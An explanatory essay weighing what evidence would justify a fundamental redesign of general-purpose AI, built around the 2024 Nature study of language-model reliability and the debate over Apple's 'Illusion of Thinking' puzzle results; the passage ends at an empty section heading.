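# From test results to redesign: how much evidence would justify a fundamental shift in general-purpose AI

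## The question and the steps from a test result to a recommendation

In September 2024 the journal *Nature* published a study of 32 language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) concludes in its abstract that the results "highlight the need for a fundamental shift" in how developers design and build general-purpose AI, particularly in high-stakes areas where people must be able to predict a system's errors.

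That sentence links three findings to a recommendation. Large, recent models still got some easy questions wrong, they often gave a wrong answer where earlier models gave none, and people checking the answers frequently missed the mistakes. The recommendation is that developers should build such systems in a fundamentally different way. This is a large step, and the sentence makes it with only the word "highlight".

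How much evidence would justify a fundamental shift in general-purpose AI? The question matters in practice because, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), policy and governance decisions increasingly rely on test results to justify claims about what a model can do, how risky it is and whether it is ready for use.

Zhou and colleagues do not define "fundamental shift". It could reasonably mean a change in what developers train a system to do, in its architecture (the layout of the network), or in the range of tasks they intend it for. Adding a safeguard around an otherwise unchanged system would not count under this reading.

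### The basic terms

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks. A chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and summarises contracts is general-purpose, whereas a chess program is narrow AI.

Most such chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text. A neural network is a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the connections. The model learns whatever skill it has at addition from examples, because no programmer writes in a rule for it. The model is also only one part of the product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat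 window, filters and web access. Fixing a fault in the product may therefore require changing the model, or only the parts around it.

"Scaling up" means making a model larger and training it on more data with more computation. For example, of the four versions of OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 series that Zhou and colleagues tested, the smallest has 350 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest has 175 billion.

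"Shaping up" means changing a trained model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, training it further on people's ratings of its answers, or filtering its output. A raw model has had none of this, and may respond to a question with text that isn't an answer. For example, Meta's LLaMA-2-70b is a raw model, and LLaMA-2-70b-chat is a shaped-up version with the same size and initial training.

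These two phrases don't cover everything developers do today. Bengio and colleagues report that, since January 2025, improvements have increasingly come from work done after initial training and from extra computation during use, which lets a "reasoning system" write out intermediate steps before it answers.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. One of the five benchmarks in the *Nature* study consists of 3,142 additions, and a program sorts each reply into correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant replies don't answer the question, and range from "I don't know" to irrelevant text. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

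### Four statements about one wrong sum

Zhou and colleagues introduce their subject with an everyday example. Users see a model add 50-digit numbers and begin to treat it as a calculator. Then it fails at "Add 3913 and 92", though it may give the right answer, 4005, to "3913 + 92 =". The example is an illustration, not one of their measurements, but it helps separate four kinds of statement that are easily confused.

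Suppose the model replied 4905. The statement "This model, given these words on this date, replied 4905" is an observation that anyone with the transcript can check. It covers only one occasion. Many models' replies depend partly on chance, so the next one may be correct.

"Language models get easy sums wrong" is a generalisation that covers sums nobody has tried and models nobody has tested. The one wrong answer also fits many other generalisations. The model may fail at sums put into words, at sums where one number is much shorter than the other, or at easy tasks of every sort. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) connects this difficulty with a riddle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", an invented word for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Both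 descriptions fit all the emeralds on record, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, a thousand more sums in the "Add X and Y" wording would not separate "fails at sums put into words" from "fails at sums", but typing "3913 + 92 =" might.

"The model gets the sum wrong because of how developers train it" is a causal explanation. It has to account for both why the model gave a wrong total and why it gave a total at all when it could have declined. For the first, Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger collections of training text may hold more difficult examples, which then dominate the training at the expense of simple ones. For the second, they note that shaping up has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain. A reader could accept the generalisation and reject both explanations.

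However many sums a model gets wrong, the errors alone cannot show that developers should build these models differently. That recommendation also needs a premise about what developers ought to do. The errors don't favour any one course of action either. Developers could connect the model to a calculator, train it to decline when it is likely to be wrong, print a warning, or stop trying to make one system do everything. They could also leave the model unchanged, on the ground that people who want a calculator can get one.

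Confusing such statements has led to mistakes in other fields. *Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012), a philosopher of science's paper on development economics, separates "it works somewhere" from "it works in general" and from "it will work for us". Its main example is a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, in districts with a rural population of about 9 million. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited this project and other nutrition programmes in the area with half to three-quarters of the fall. The Bank then funded a project in Bangladesh on the same model. After six years, according to an assessment by Save the Children UK, malnutrition was as common inside the project areas as outside them, even though caregivers inside them knew more about feeding children. The project had succeeded in Tamil Nadu, but that was not enough evidence that the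 same model would work in Bangladesh.

Those economists had at least tested what they recommended. A benchmark that exposes a fault in existing models doesn't test a remedy, so the argument from an arithmetic error to a redesign needs an extra step.

### The argument in five premises

In a later paper Cartwright (2013), in *Evidence, Argument and Prediction*, holds that a fact is never evidence for a conclusion all by itself. It is evidence relative to an argument, where it stands as one premise among others, and without those others the same fact may be irrelevant. An argument is also only as strong as its weakest premise, which is often one that nobody has bothered to state. The remedy for that is to state them. An argument from a test result to a redesign needs five:

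1. Measurement: the test measures reliability.
2. Persistence: the result holds for the systems that the recommendation would govern.
3. Cause: the design of those systems produces the result.
4. Remedy: the proposed change would remove the result at bearable cost.
5. Value: the flaw matters enough to warrant the change.

Therefore, the argument concludes, developers should make the change.

Measurement can fail even when the transcript is perfect. A scoring program might mark "4,005" as wrong because of the comma. It might also mark every sum correctly but measure arithmetic skill when the property at issue is reliability. Zhou and colleagues use "reliability" to mean that errors follow a pattern people can understand and adjust to. A low score does not necessarily mean low reliability in this sense. Early models failed at simple addition so predictably that nobody used them for it.

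Persistence matters because the recommendation is for the models that developers build next, rather than the models of 2023. If the new models get 3913 plus 92 right every time, or pass the sum to a calculator, the old result is no longer a reason to change them. Zhou and colleagues note that they left out models that delegate tasks to outside tools or use sophisticated reasoning techniques, and that these may show different dynamics.

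The Cause step depends heavily on what "design" means. Zhou and colleagues themselves caution against a "rush to conclude" that every kind of scaling up and shaping up is unsuitable. The problem may be that developers were aiming for high benchmark scores and a model that looks diligent because it always gives some answer. If so, the same methods might be adequate with a different target.

Judging Remedy includes weighing a fix's drawbacks. A model that declined every sum it was at all likely to get wrong would give fewer wrong totals, but it would probably also decline some sums it would have got right. Remedy can also hold without Cause, at least up to a point. If a new kind of model didn't fail at easy sums in ordinary use, people could sensibly adopt it without knowing why the old kind failed. But the word "fundamental" makes Cause relevant again. A calculator attached to the old model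 also deals with the sum, and the usual reason for preferring a new design is the causal claim that the old design will go on producing faults of the same kind.

As for Value, the harm an error does depends on how the answer is used. A wrong total does little harm in a pub quiz but may do a great deal in a drug dose. Cartwright and Stegenga, writing on evidence for social policy, treat whether a policy will reach its stated goal as only one of many considerations in deciding on it. Reynolds makes the same distinction in a worked example about a law firm considering an AI research assistant. The firm cannot authorise the assistant on measured defects and review costs alone. It must also weigh its professional obligations, state how much error it will tolerate, and compare the assistant with the alternatives, including having no assistant.

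If any of the five premises is false, the argument fails, although its conclusion might still be right for some other reason. Even someone who is 90% sure of each premise should be only about 59% sure that all five are true, if the doubts are independent. Cartwright requires true premises and a deductively valid argument, and she leaves degrees of belief out of her definition of evidence. Most practical decisions can't meet her standard, but the list of premises is useful even to someone who accepts less than certainty about each.

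### When the evidence does not join up

Good evidence for every premise can still fail to support the conclusion, because the evidence must be about the same thing at every step. Reynolds gives an invented example. In one study, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the relevant text comes with the question. In another, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. Both figures can be accurate while one in five finished memos omits a court decision that controls the outcome, because neither study measured omissions, and multiplying the percentages would hide that gap.

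Reynolds checks whether two studies address the same question by comparing the object they tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome they recorded and the period they cover. The same check applies to the evidence for a proposed redesign. One team might find that models from 2023 fail at easy sums, and another that human ratings make a small model answer medical questions too confidently. A third might train a model to decline to answer and see fewer errors on trivia. Even if all three papers had "unreliable" in their titles, their results together would not establish that human ratings cause the failures at sums, or that training a model to decline would fix them.

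### Who decides

"Policy" here covers developers' own design decisions as well as government rules. Reynolds uses the word for a firm's choice of when its lawyers may rely on an AI draft, and Bengio and colleagues list both developers and governments among those whose decisions will shape general-purpose AI. Developers are the first to make many of the choices that bear on a wrong sum, such as what to reward in training, whether "I don't know" should count against a model, and which uses to advertise. A government could legislate on the same matters, for instance by requiring that a system for hospitals be able to decline a question.

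Both kinds of decision-maker need all five premises, but they don't have to demand equally strong support for them. A developer who picks the wrong training target may be able to correct it in the next model. A legislature that acts too early risks entrenching a measure that doesn't work, as Bengio and colleagues warn, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) accordingly makes reversibility one of the factors against which an assessor must justify the evidence required.

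## What the 2024 Nature study measured and found

Zhou and colleagues based their recommendation on a particular set of models and questions, and all five premises depend on that selection. The 32 models date from 2020 to 2023 and belong to three families. Ten are GPT models from OpenAI, ranging from the four GPT-3 models of 2020 to two versions of GPT-4 built in March and June 2023. Ten are LLaMA models from Meta, which released the trained parameters so that other people could run the models. The other twelve are BLOOM models from BigScience, an open project of the scientific community.

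The GPT models matter because they led the field at the time and influenced how other developers built theirs. LLaMA and BLOOM are useful because they include raw and shaped-up versions of the same model, which allows a controlled comparison. Across the three families, 17 models are raw and 15 are shaped up.

### The questions

The study used five benchmarks, each with its own measure of how hard an item is for people.

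| Benchmark | Task | Items | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | How little known the city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | People's ratings of difficulty |
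| Transforms | Rework a given text as instructed | 730 | Length of the texts, combined with the number of single-character edits between input and output |

The sums are randomly generated, and the anagrams are scrambled versions of words common on the web. The locality questions draw on a database of the world's cities, and a typical one asks for the largest city less than 98 km from Altea. The science questions combine 1,000 basic ones from OpenBookQA with 544 graduate-level ones from GPQA, which covers biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the GPQA questions so that a web search wouldn't give away the answers.

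Transforms, the benchmark closest to office work, has 73 tasks with ten items each. In one item, the model gets the medical history of a retired naval officer and must list his prescribed drugs in alphabetical order, without repetitions. In another, it must cut 15 minutes from each keynote in a conference agenda and move the later sessions forward.

Zhou and colleagues gave each model every question in 15 wordings, such as "Make the addition of 24427 and 7120". They took or adapted the wordings from textbooks, exams, scientific papers and the internet, because they wanted prompts that a person would naturally type. They set every model's "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, to zero. A change in the reply should therefore come mostly from a change in the question. They also left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot product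 adds to every conversation. The results therefore describe models with little added to them, although OpenAI's moderation filter still applied to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

The models produced about 4.2 million replies, too many to mark by hand. Zhou and colleagues marked them with simple rules and text-matching patterns, and they report that the marks are very accurate. Others can check this because the team released the replies, the marks, the marking rules and the material from their human studies, according to the *llm-reliability* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of research software. They encrypted the data files to keep the questions out of the text that developers collect for training future models.

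### What counts as easy

The study's difficulty scale runs from 0 to 100, and a value of 35 means people expect 35% of average people to fail. To build it, Zhou and colleagues ran a survey, which they call S1, on Prolific, an online service that recruits paid research participants. The survey recorded both how hard people thought the tasks were and how well they did on them. The researchers then chose the question features that best matched people's expectations, such as the number of carries for sums and the number of letters for anagrams. They converted each count into a value on the common scale using an S-shaped curve fitted to the survey answers. For science, they used people's ratings of the questions directly because the existing collections already included them.

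On this scale, unscrambling "efe" (fee) has a difficulty of 18, "ngiotuq" (quoting) 50, and the 16 letters of "acknowledgements" 97. Adding 24427 and 7120, which takes one carry, scores 35, meaning people expected about one person in three to get it wrong. The sum from the paper's introduction, 3913 plus 92, is easy but takes two carries, so it would score higher.

On some benchmarks, even the easier questions are hard for most people. The three locality questions printed as examples, including one about the surroundings of Toronto, all have difficulty scores above 91. Zhou and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty and divided them into 30 equal groups. The lowest group is easy relative to the rest of the benchmark, but for locality it may still consist of questions that most people would expect to get wrong. If so, a model that misses them has not failed at something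 everyone can do. The claim about easy questions is more convincing for short anagrams or simple edits, such as picking the domain out of an email address, which scores 39.

### Three kinds of reply

Most benchmarks divide replies into right and wrong. Zhou and colleagues count avoidant replies (a) separately from correct (c) and incorrect (i) ones, so they can measure both how many replies are correct and how many are "prudent", meaning correct or avoidant (c + a). They also calculate i/(a + i), the share of wrong answers among all replies that aren't correct. They call a high value "ultracrepidarian", an old word for people who give opinions on matters beyond their knowledge.

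These measures can move in different directions. In an invented example, an old model answers 100 questions with 30 correct replies, 50 avoidant and 20 wrong, while a new one gives 60 correct, 5 avoidant and 35 wrong. The new model is right twice as often, but its prudence has fallen from 80% to 65%, and the share of its failures that look like answers has risen from 29% (20 out of 70) to 88% (35 out of 40). Someone who can easily check answers would want the new model, but the choice is harder for someone who has to act on them unchecked, because the number of wrong replies has also risen from 20 to 35.

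*Prompting stability* measures how much a question's wording affects whether a model answers it correctly. The score averages two chances. The first is the chance that a model that got a question right in one wording will get it right again in a wording picked at random. The second is the chance that a model that did not get a question right in one wording will fail again in a wording picked at random. The average is rescaled from the range 0.5–1 to 0–100, and a score of 100 means that the wording makes no difference. Because the two chances count equally, a model can be stable partly by failing at the same questions every time.

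*Difficulty concordance* measures how close a model comes to getting everything right up to some level of difficulty and nothing right beyond it, which would be perfect concordance. If success declines along an S-shaped curve, the score depends on the curve's maximum slope. Concordance is a stricter measure than correlation. A model whose accuracy falls smoothly from 90% on easy questions to 10% on hard ones shows a strong correlation with difficulty, but its users still can't find a level of difficulty below which it is safe.

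Zhou and colleagues calculate both quantities, and the plain share of replies, in two versions, counting either correct or prudent replies as successes. They average the resulting six indicators over the five benchmarks. Shaped-up models compare with raw models as follows.

| Indicator | Success = correct | Success = correct or avoidant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies | Higher | Lower |
| Prompting stability | Higher | Higher |
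| Difficulty concordance | Lower | Little different |

Shaped-up models do better on three indicators, worse on two and about the same on one. The title calls newer models "less reliable" in reference to the two that fell, and it uses "reliable" in the paper's sense, which is that people can anticipate a model's errors. A reader who takes "reliable" to mean that a model is usually right, or that its answers are equally good however a question is phrased, could conclude from the same table that reliability had improved.

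GPT-4 (the June version), LLaMA-2-70b-chat and BLOOMz-176b, the strongest shaped-up models in their families, have the best correctness and stability among the shaped-up models but match or trail weaker ones on the other indicators. Zhou and colleagues see fluctuation on those indicators rather than a clear trend. They also advise researchers never to report the six averages without a breakdown, which in places does give a different picture from the averages.

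### Easy questions and hard ones

People's sense of difficulty is a fairly good guide to where a model will fail. In all three model families, the share of correct answers drops as questions get harder for people, and the correlations are high everywhere except for BLOOM on addition. Zhou and colleagues list this as finding F1a. A person who finds a question hard therefore has some reason to doubt the model's answer, even when the answer shows no sign of uncertainty.

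The models were still unreliable on easy questions (finding F1b). At the lowest difficulty level, no LLaMA model reached 60% correct after correcting for lucky guesses on the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy questions. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on easy to medium questions.

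Concordance can fall because a model has improved, so F1b doesn't show that newer models got worse at easy questions. If one model gets the easier half of a test entirely right and the harder half entirely wrong, and another gets 90% of the easier half and 70% of the harder half, the second has the better total, 80% against 50%, but the lower concordance. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the real models, which improved on hard items while problems with easy ones persisted. The newer models lost the clear boundary between questions they get right and questions they get wrong. Without that boundary, a user can never quite learn where to stop trusting a model.

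How serious this is depends on how rare errors must be for an area to count as safe, and descriptions of the findings differ on that point. The *Nature* article says there is no range of difficulty in which errors are "improbable". In *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (2024), a press release from Universitat Politècnica de València, co-author Yael Moros Daval says that models "are not 100% accurate even on simple tasks", and so have no zone in which people can trust them to work perfectly. That standard is much stricter, and GPT-4's near-perfect results over a range of science questions would not meet it, though errors in that range might well count as improbable. The article doesn't give an error rate that would settle the matter.

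Errors that people can't anticipate may be predictable by other means. Researchers from the same institute in Valencia have since helped to develop ADeLe, a method for predicting whether a model will succeed at a task it has not yet tried. Universitat Politècnica de València (2026) puts its accuracy at around 90%. That would help a developer or a company choosing a model more than it would help somebody using a chatbot, who still has only their own sense of what is hard.

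### Wrong answers where there used to be none

The finding most relevant to design, F2a, is that scaling up and shaping up models replaces avoidance with wrong answers. In the GPT family, avoidance drops drastically between GPT-3 ada, the smallest of the 2020 models, and text-davinci-003, a shaped-up model from 2022, and wrong answers increasingly take its place. Avoidance rises slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappears in GPT-4. The change is similar but milder in the LLaMA family.

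Comparing models across a whole family cannot separate the two influences, because OpenAI's later models differ from its earlier ones in several ways at once. But LLaMA-2 comes in three sizes and BLOOM in six, and each size has a raw and a shaped-up version with the same original training. If the two versions behave differently, the shaping up is the likely reason.

Zhou and colleagues plotted these models, together with the other raw ones, against the amount of computation that went into training them. The range is wide, with more than a thousand times as much computation behind LLaMA-2-70b as behind GPT-3 ada. Two patterns stand out:

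- Shaped-up models avoid much less than raw ones and give many more wrong answers.
- With more computation, models give more correct answers but no fewer wrong ones. Among raw models the share of wrong answers actually rises considerably.

In the second pattern, correct and wrong answers can both increase if the third kind of reply, avoidance, decreases enough. As a result, i/(a + i) rises steeply, which means that when larger models don't give the right answer, they are more likely than smaller ones to give a wrong one.

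The paired comparison is the most careful part of the study, and it makes it hard to attribute the loss of avoidance to size alone. But "shaping up" meant different things in the two families. BigScience fine-tuned its BLOOMz models on examples of many tasks, without human ratings or safety training, while Meta used both for the LLaMA-2 chat models. The comparison can therefore show that shaping up as a whole made a difference, but not which part of it did. A minor problem is that Zhou and colleagues ran the largest BLOOM pair under different conditions, compressing the shaped-up model to fit it on their computers and using an outside service for the raw one. GPT-4, where avoidance came closest to vanishing, is missing from the plot because OpenAI has not said how much computation went into it and never released a raw version to pair with it.

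Raw models mostly avoided questions by producing text that nobody could take for an answer, so their users often got gibberish instead of a wrong answer. When shaped-up models avoid a question, they more often say that they don't know. Zhou and colleagues count this as a positive trend, but it is not consistent and doesn't make up for the general decline in avoidance.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

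If a model declined more often as questions got harder, it could answer the easy ones and leave the hard ones to people. The tested models did not do this. Avoidance correlated only weakly with difficulty in the last three GPT models on anagrams, locality and science, and in a few LLaMA models on anagrams and science. Elsewhere, avoidance rose at first and then levelled off while errors kept increasing.

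The person reading the answer is then the last check. In a second survey, S2, Zhou and colleagues showed participants questions with models' replies and asked them to judge each reply as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or say they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer as correct, and this was rare enough to suggest a safe area only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Both are simple to verify. People can check whether "quoting" uses up the letters of "ngiotuq" without being good at anagrams, whereas checking a claim about the largest city near Altea takes as much knowledge as answering the question. The technology news site Futurism reports that participants misjudged the accuracy of answers 10% to 40% of the time.

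More surprisingly, participants could tell when a question was hard, yet they often accepted wrong answers to hard questions. They did so even though they could answer "unsure", which Universitat Politècnica de València takes as a sign of overconfidence. Finding F2b combines this result with the weak link between avoidance and difficulty.

S2 is the main evidence for the claim that human oversight cannot make up for the models' errors, but it best supports that claim for non-experts. Most participants were non-experts judging replies across several subjects, much like members of the public who ask a chatbot about something unfamiliar. A pharmacist checking a list of drugs knows the subject and has a reason to be careful, so she might well catch more errors, though the survey didn't measure how many more.

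### The effect of wording

The newer models improved most clearly in being less sensitive to wording. The raw models could succeed or fail at a question depending on how Zhou and colleagues phrased it, even on addition, where every phrasing makes the task clear. GPT-3 davinci and the raw LLaMA models could handle some easy questions only when the wording was carefully chosen. The shaped-up models are more stable, with a large improvement in the GPT family and a more modest one in LLaMA.

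This is a gain for ordinary users. People who had never heard of "prompt engineering", which means finding wording that gets good results from a model, were badly served by a system that needed it for simple sums. But results still vary somewhat with wording at every level of difficulty, so Zhou and colleagues conclude in F3a that users of the newer models may still have to worry about wording.

Finding F3b is that some prompt wordings depart from the average pattern, leading to fewer errors on hard questions but more on easy ones. A user who tries several phrasings on a difficult problem and keeps the one that works might therefore get worse answers to simple questions than before. The study was not designed to measure how often this happens to real users.

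### The limits of the result

One of the three limitations Zhou and colleagues state is that they recruited mostly non-experts, which raises the difficulty values on benchmarks that the general public finds hard. They accepted this deliberately because using a single population makes the values comparable across subjects. The scale therefore doesn't reflect which chemistry questions a chemist would find easy, and concordance with experts' expectations might be better or worse than the paper reports.

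Zhou and colleagues also did not know how often people use each kind of prompt. Their main results give the 15 wordings equal weight, though in real use one may be a hundred times as common as another. They also spread the locality questions as evenly as they could across levels of difficulty. This is sensible for studying trends, but it probably gives obscure cities a larger share of the questions than they have in real use. The study's error rates therefore do not estimate how often ChatGPT users in 2023 got wrong answers.

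The last is the choice of models. The study covers three families, none of which includes tool-using or reasoning systems. Zhou and colleagues justify the choice by citing OpenAI's influence on other developers and the openness of the other two families. These are good reasons for studying the three families, but the families don't represent all general-purpose AI, even as it stood in 2023.

The slow pace of publication made this last limitation worse. Pablo Haya Coll, a researcher in computational linguistics, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), that *Nature* received the paper in June 2023 and published it more than a year later. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4o and o1, a reasoning system. Haya thought the conclusions would probably extend to GPT-4o, which resembles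 its predecessors, but he saw a significant improvement when he tried the paper's example questions on a preview version of o1. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples, which they described as anecdotal, of o1 and other new models showing the old faults. Hand-picked examples can show that a fault still occurs or that a model now answers a particular question correctly, but not whether errors have become rare. The 2024 study has systematic results on error rates only for models released up to 2023.

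## How findings turn into recommendations as they are reported

The title of the *Nature* study states that larger and more instructable models "become less reliable", but in the abstract Zhou and colleagues write that such models "may have become less reliable". The title could be a general law about what happens whenever developers enlarge a model and fine-tune it, while the abstract makes a tentative claim about what has happened so far. A decision about future models needs something like the general law, but the study's data end in 2023 and support only the tentative claim.

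### One claim in four places

The recommendation also varies, and it is milder in the body of the article than "fundamental shift" suggests. Zhou and colleagues propose collecting more data on which questions people find hard and which errors they overlook. Developers could then build this into the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so that training penalises a model for failing where people don't expect it or won't notice. Developers might also give specialised medical models an option to decline to answer, or use a second AI system to supervise them. A new loss function would change what developers train a model to do, which could reasonably be called a fundamental shift, but it would not change the architecture. The supervisor would be an added safeguard. The study did not test any of these ideas.

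| Where | On reliability | On redesign | Limits mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "become less reliable" | Nothing | None |
| Abstract | "may have become less reliable" | Findings "highlight the need for a fundamental shift" | Need is greatest in high-stakes areas |
| Body | The effects "may well" come from what developers were aiming for | New training data and targets, options to decline, AI supervisors | Mostly non-expert participants, unknown frequency of prompts, no tool-using or reasoning models |
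| Press release | "increasingly unreliable" | "Therefore, a fundamental change is needed" | Need is greatest in high-risk uses |

The last row comes from Universitat Politècnica de València, where most of the team worked. In the release, co-author Wout Schellaert says models are becoming increasingly unreliable "from a human point of view", a qualification that the headline lacks. His "therefore" is also stronger than the abstract's "highlight". He presents the redesign as a consequence of the findings, without mentioning what causes the errors or whether a different design would remove them. Since this wording comes from a co-author, it isn't a journalist's misreading of the paper.

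The release also makes claims about a longer period than the study covered. In 2022, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that the mismatch between what people and models find hard might diminish "over time", and the release says the study shows this has not happened. The newest models in the study date from 2023, about a year after the prediction. The release adds that researchers "further found" the same problems in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The article has no results for either model, and the team elsewhere called its examples from newer models anecdotal. On EurekAlert, a distribution service for science news, the copy from Universitat Politècnica de València is labelled "Peer-Reviewed Publication". The label is accurate for the *Nature* article, but a reader could easily assume it also covers the sentence about o1.

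### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 an Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), set off a much louder argument. It tested reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. These models had done well on mathematics benchmarks, and some researchers saw them as a significant step towards more general AI.

Shojaee and colleagues doubted that the benchmark scores could bear that weight. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, people scored higher on the 2025 paper than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 questions were, if anything, easier. The models scored lower on them. One possible explanation is that the 2024 questions had found their way into the training text, in which case part of the earlier success was recall. To avoid this problem, the researchers used puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time:

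- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 31 for five discs and 255 for eight.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row change sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
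- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

Each model tried each puzzle 25 times at each size, and a program checked every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, or word fragments. The most careful comparison was between the reasoning and ordinary versions of the same model. On small puzzles the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero.

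The paper also found that as puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write less reasoning, even though it had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to carry it out, didn't help. Their failures were also erratic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before its fiftieth move with twelve. It solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time, yet failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, and therefore in the models' training data.

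The paper's wording varies as much as the *Nature* study's. The title calls thinking an illusion. In the conclusion, the results "suggest" that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers" to general reasoning. In a section on limitations, the researchers add that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning tasks and that they mostly had no access to the models' internal workings. They mention implications for the design of such models but don't recommend a new design.

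### From eight discs to generative AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, went further. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks handle cases like those in their training data but tend to fail on others, and he took the Apple results as strong support for this view. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, an essay on his own site, he concludes that nobody can just give o3 or Claude a complex problem and expect the model to work reliably. He also thinks language models are not a direct route to beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

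The *Guardian* ran a shorter version, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, on 10 June 2025. In it, Marcus adds that "we can never fully trust generative AI". The evidence is the same in both versions, but a warning about particular products has become a permanent judgment about a whole technology. The column also leaves out his statement that deep learning isn't dead and that other forms of it may eventually thrive, especially forms that work better with symbols.

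The column's headline combines two facts that don't belong together: a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the Tower of Hanoi, according to Marcus, and the models failed at eight discs. Marcus concedes that many people fail at eight discs too, but answers that people invented computers to do such long, tedious tasks reliably, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with that reliability. This is a reasonable thing to want from a machine, but it doesn't establish that a system which fails at eight discs cannot reason, since people who fail at eight discs can still reason. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple paper's lead authors, gave Marcus a better argument, that the models failed even when they were given the procedure.

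Marcus also writes in the column that the paper "resoundingly rebuts" the hope that larger models will solve these problems. Shojaee and colleagues compared models with and without written-out reasoning. They did not set out to compare small models with large ones, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether larger models will solve these problems.

The title may have drawn some of the attention. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who says he only skimmed the paper, thought it got far more attention than it deserved because the title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped.

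### A rebuttal with the opposite fault

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. It attributes the collapse mainly to the experiment's design. Lawsen says the AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing.

One objection is plainly right. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat in all their larger puzzles. They therefore marked models as failing puzzles that nobody could have solved. Those puzzles don't count as evidence, but the models' failure with three pairs still does, because that puzzle has a solution.

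The objection about length is weaker. A complete answer to a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes a very long list of moves, and Lawsen argues that models cut it short because they run out of tokens or expect to. At about ten tokens a move, though, an eight-disc solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and 64,000 are enough for twelve discs. Most models failed before nine. A first version of the comment had put the limit at six or seven discs, on the assumption that models rewrite the whole list at every step. After commenters pointed out that they don't, Lawsen corrected the calculation but kept the conclusion, now arguing that models choose to stop early. The evidence for this is a line in one model's output, from someone else's replication, about stopping to avoid making the answer too long. That could explain an unfinished list, but it doesn't explain wrong moves near the beginning of one.

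Lawsen also discusses a statistical argument that would help explain the collapse. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and a solution has T tokens, the chance of a perfect solution is p^T. With 10,000 tokens, a model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time produces a perfect solution only about 37% of the time. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability as solutions get longer.

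A constant error rate probably isn't the full explanation here. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so if the error rate were constant, the chance of solving eight would be roughly the square of the chance of solving seven. Marcus reports that Claude solved seven discs a little under 80% of the time, so it should have solved eight about 64% of the time, but it hardly ever did. The error rate must have risen with the size of the puzzle, which also fits the early mistake with twelve discs.

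Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They did this with "very high accuracy", which Lawsen takes as a demonstration of "intact reasoning capabilities". This treats success on one task as proof of a general ability, which is the opposite of Marcus's error. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for programming students and, as Marcus notes, the web is full of code that solves it, so a model could have produced the program from memory. Lawsen also admits in a footnote that he ran too few trials for a statistically strong result. The test does show that users can get a program that solves the puzzle, but not whether a model could work out a procedure it had never seen.

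### What the re-tests found

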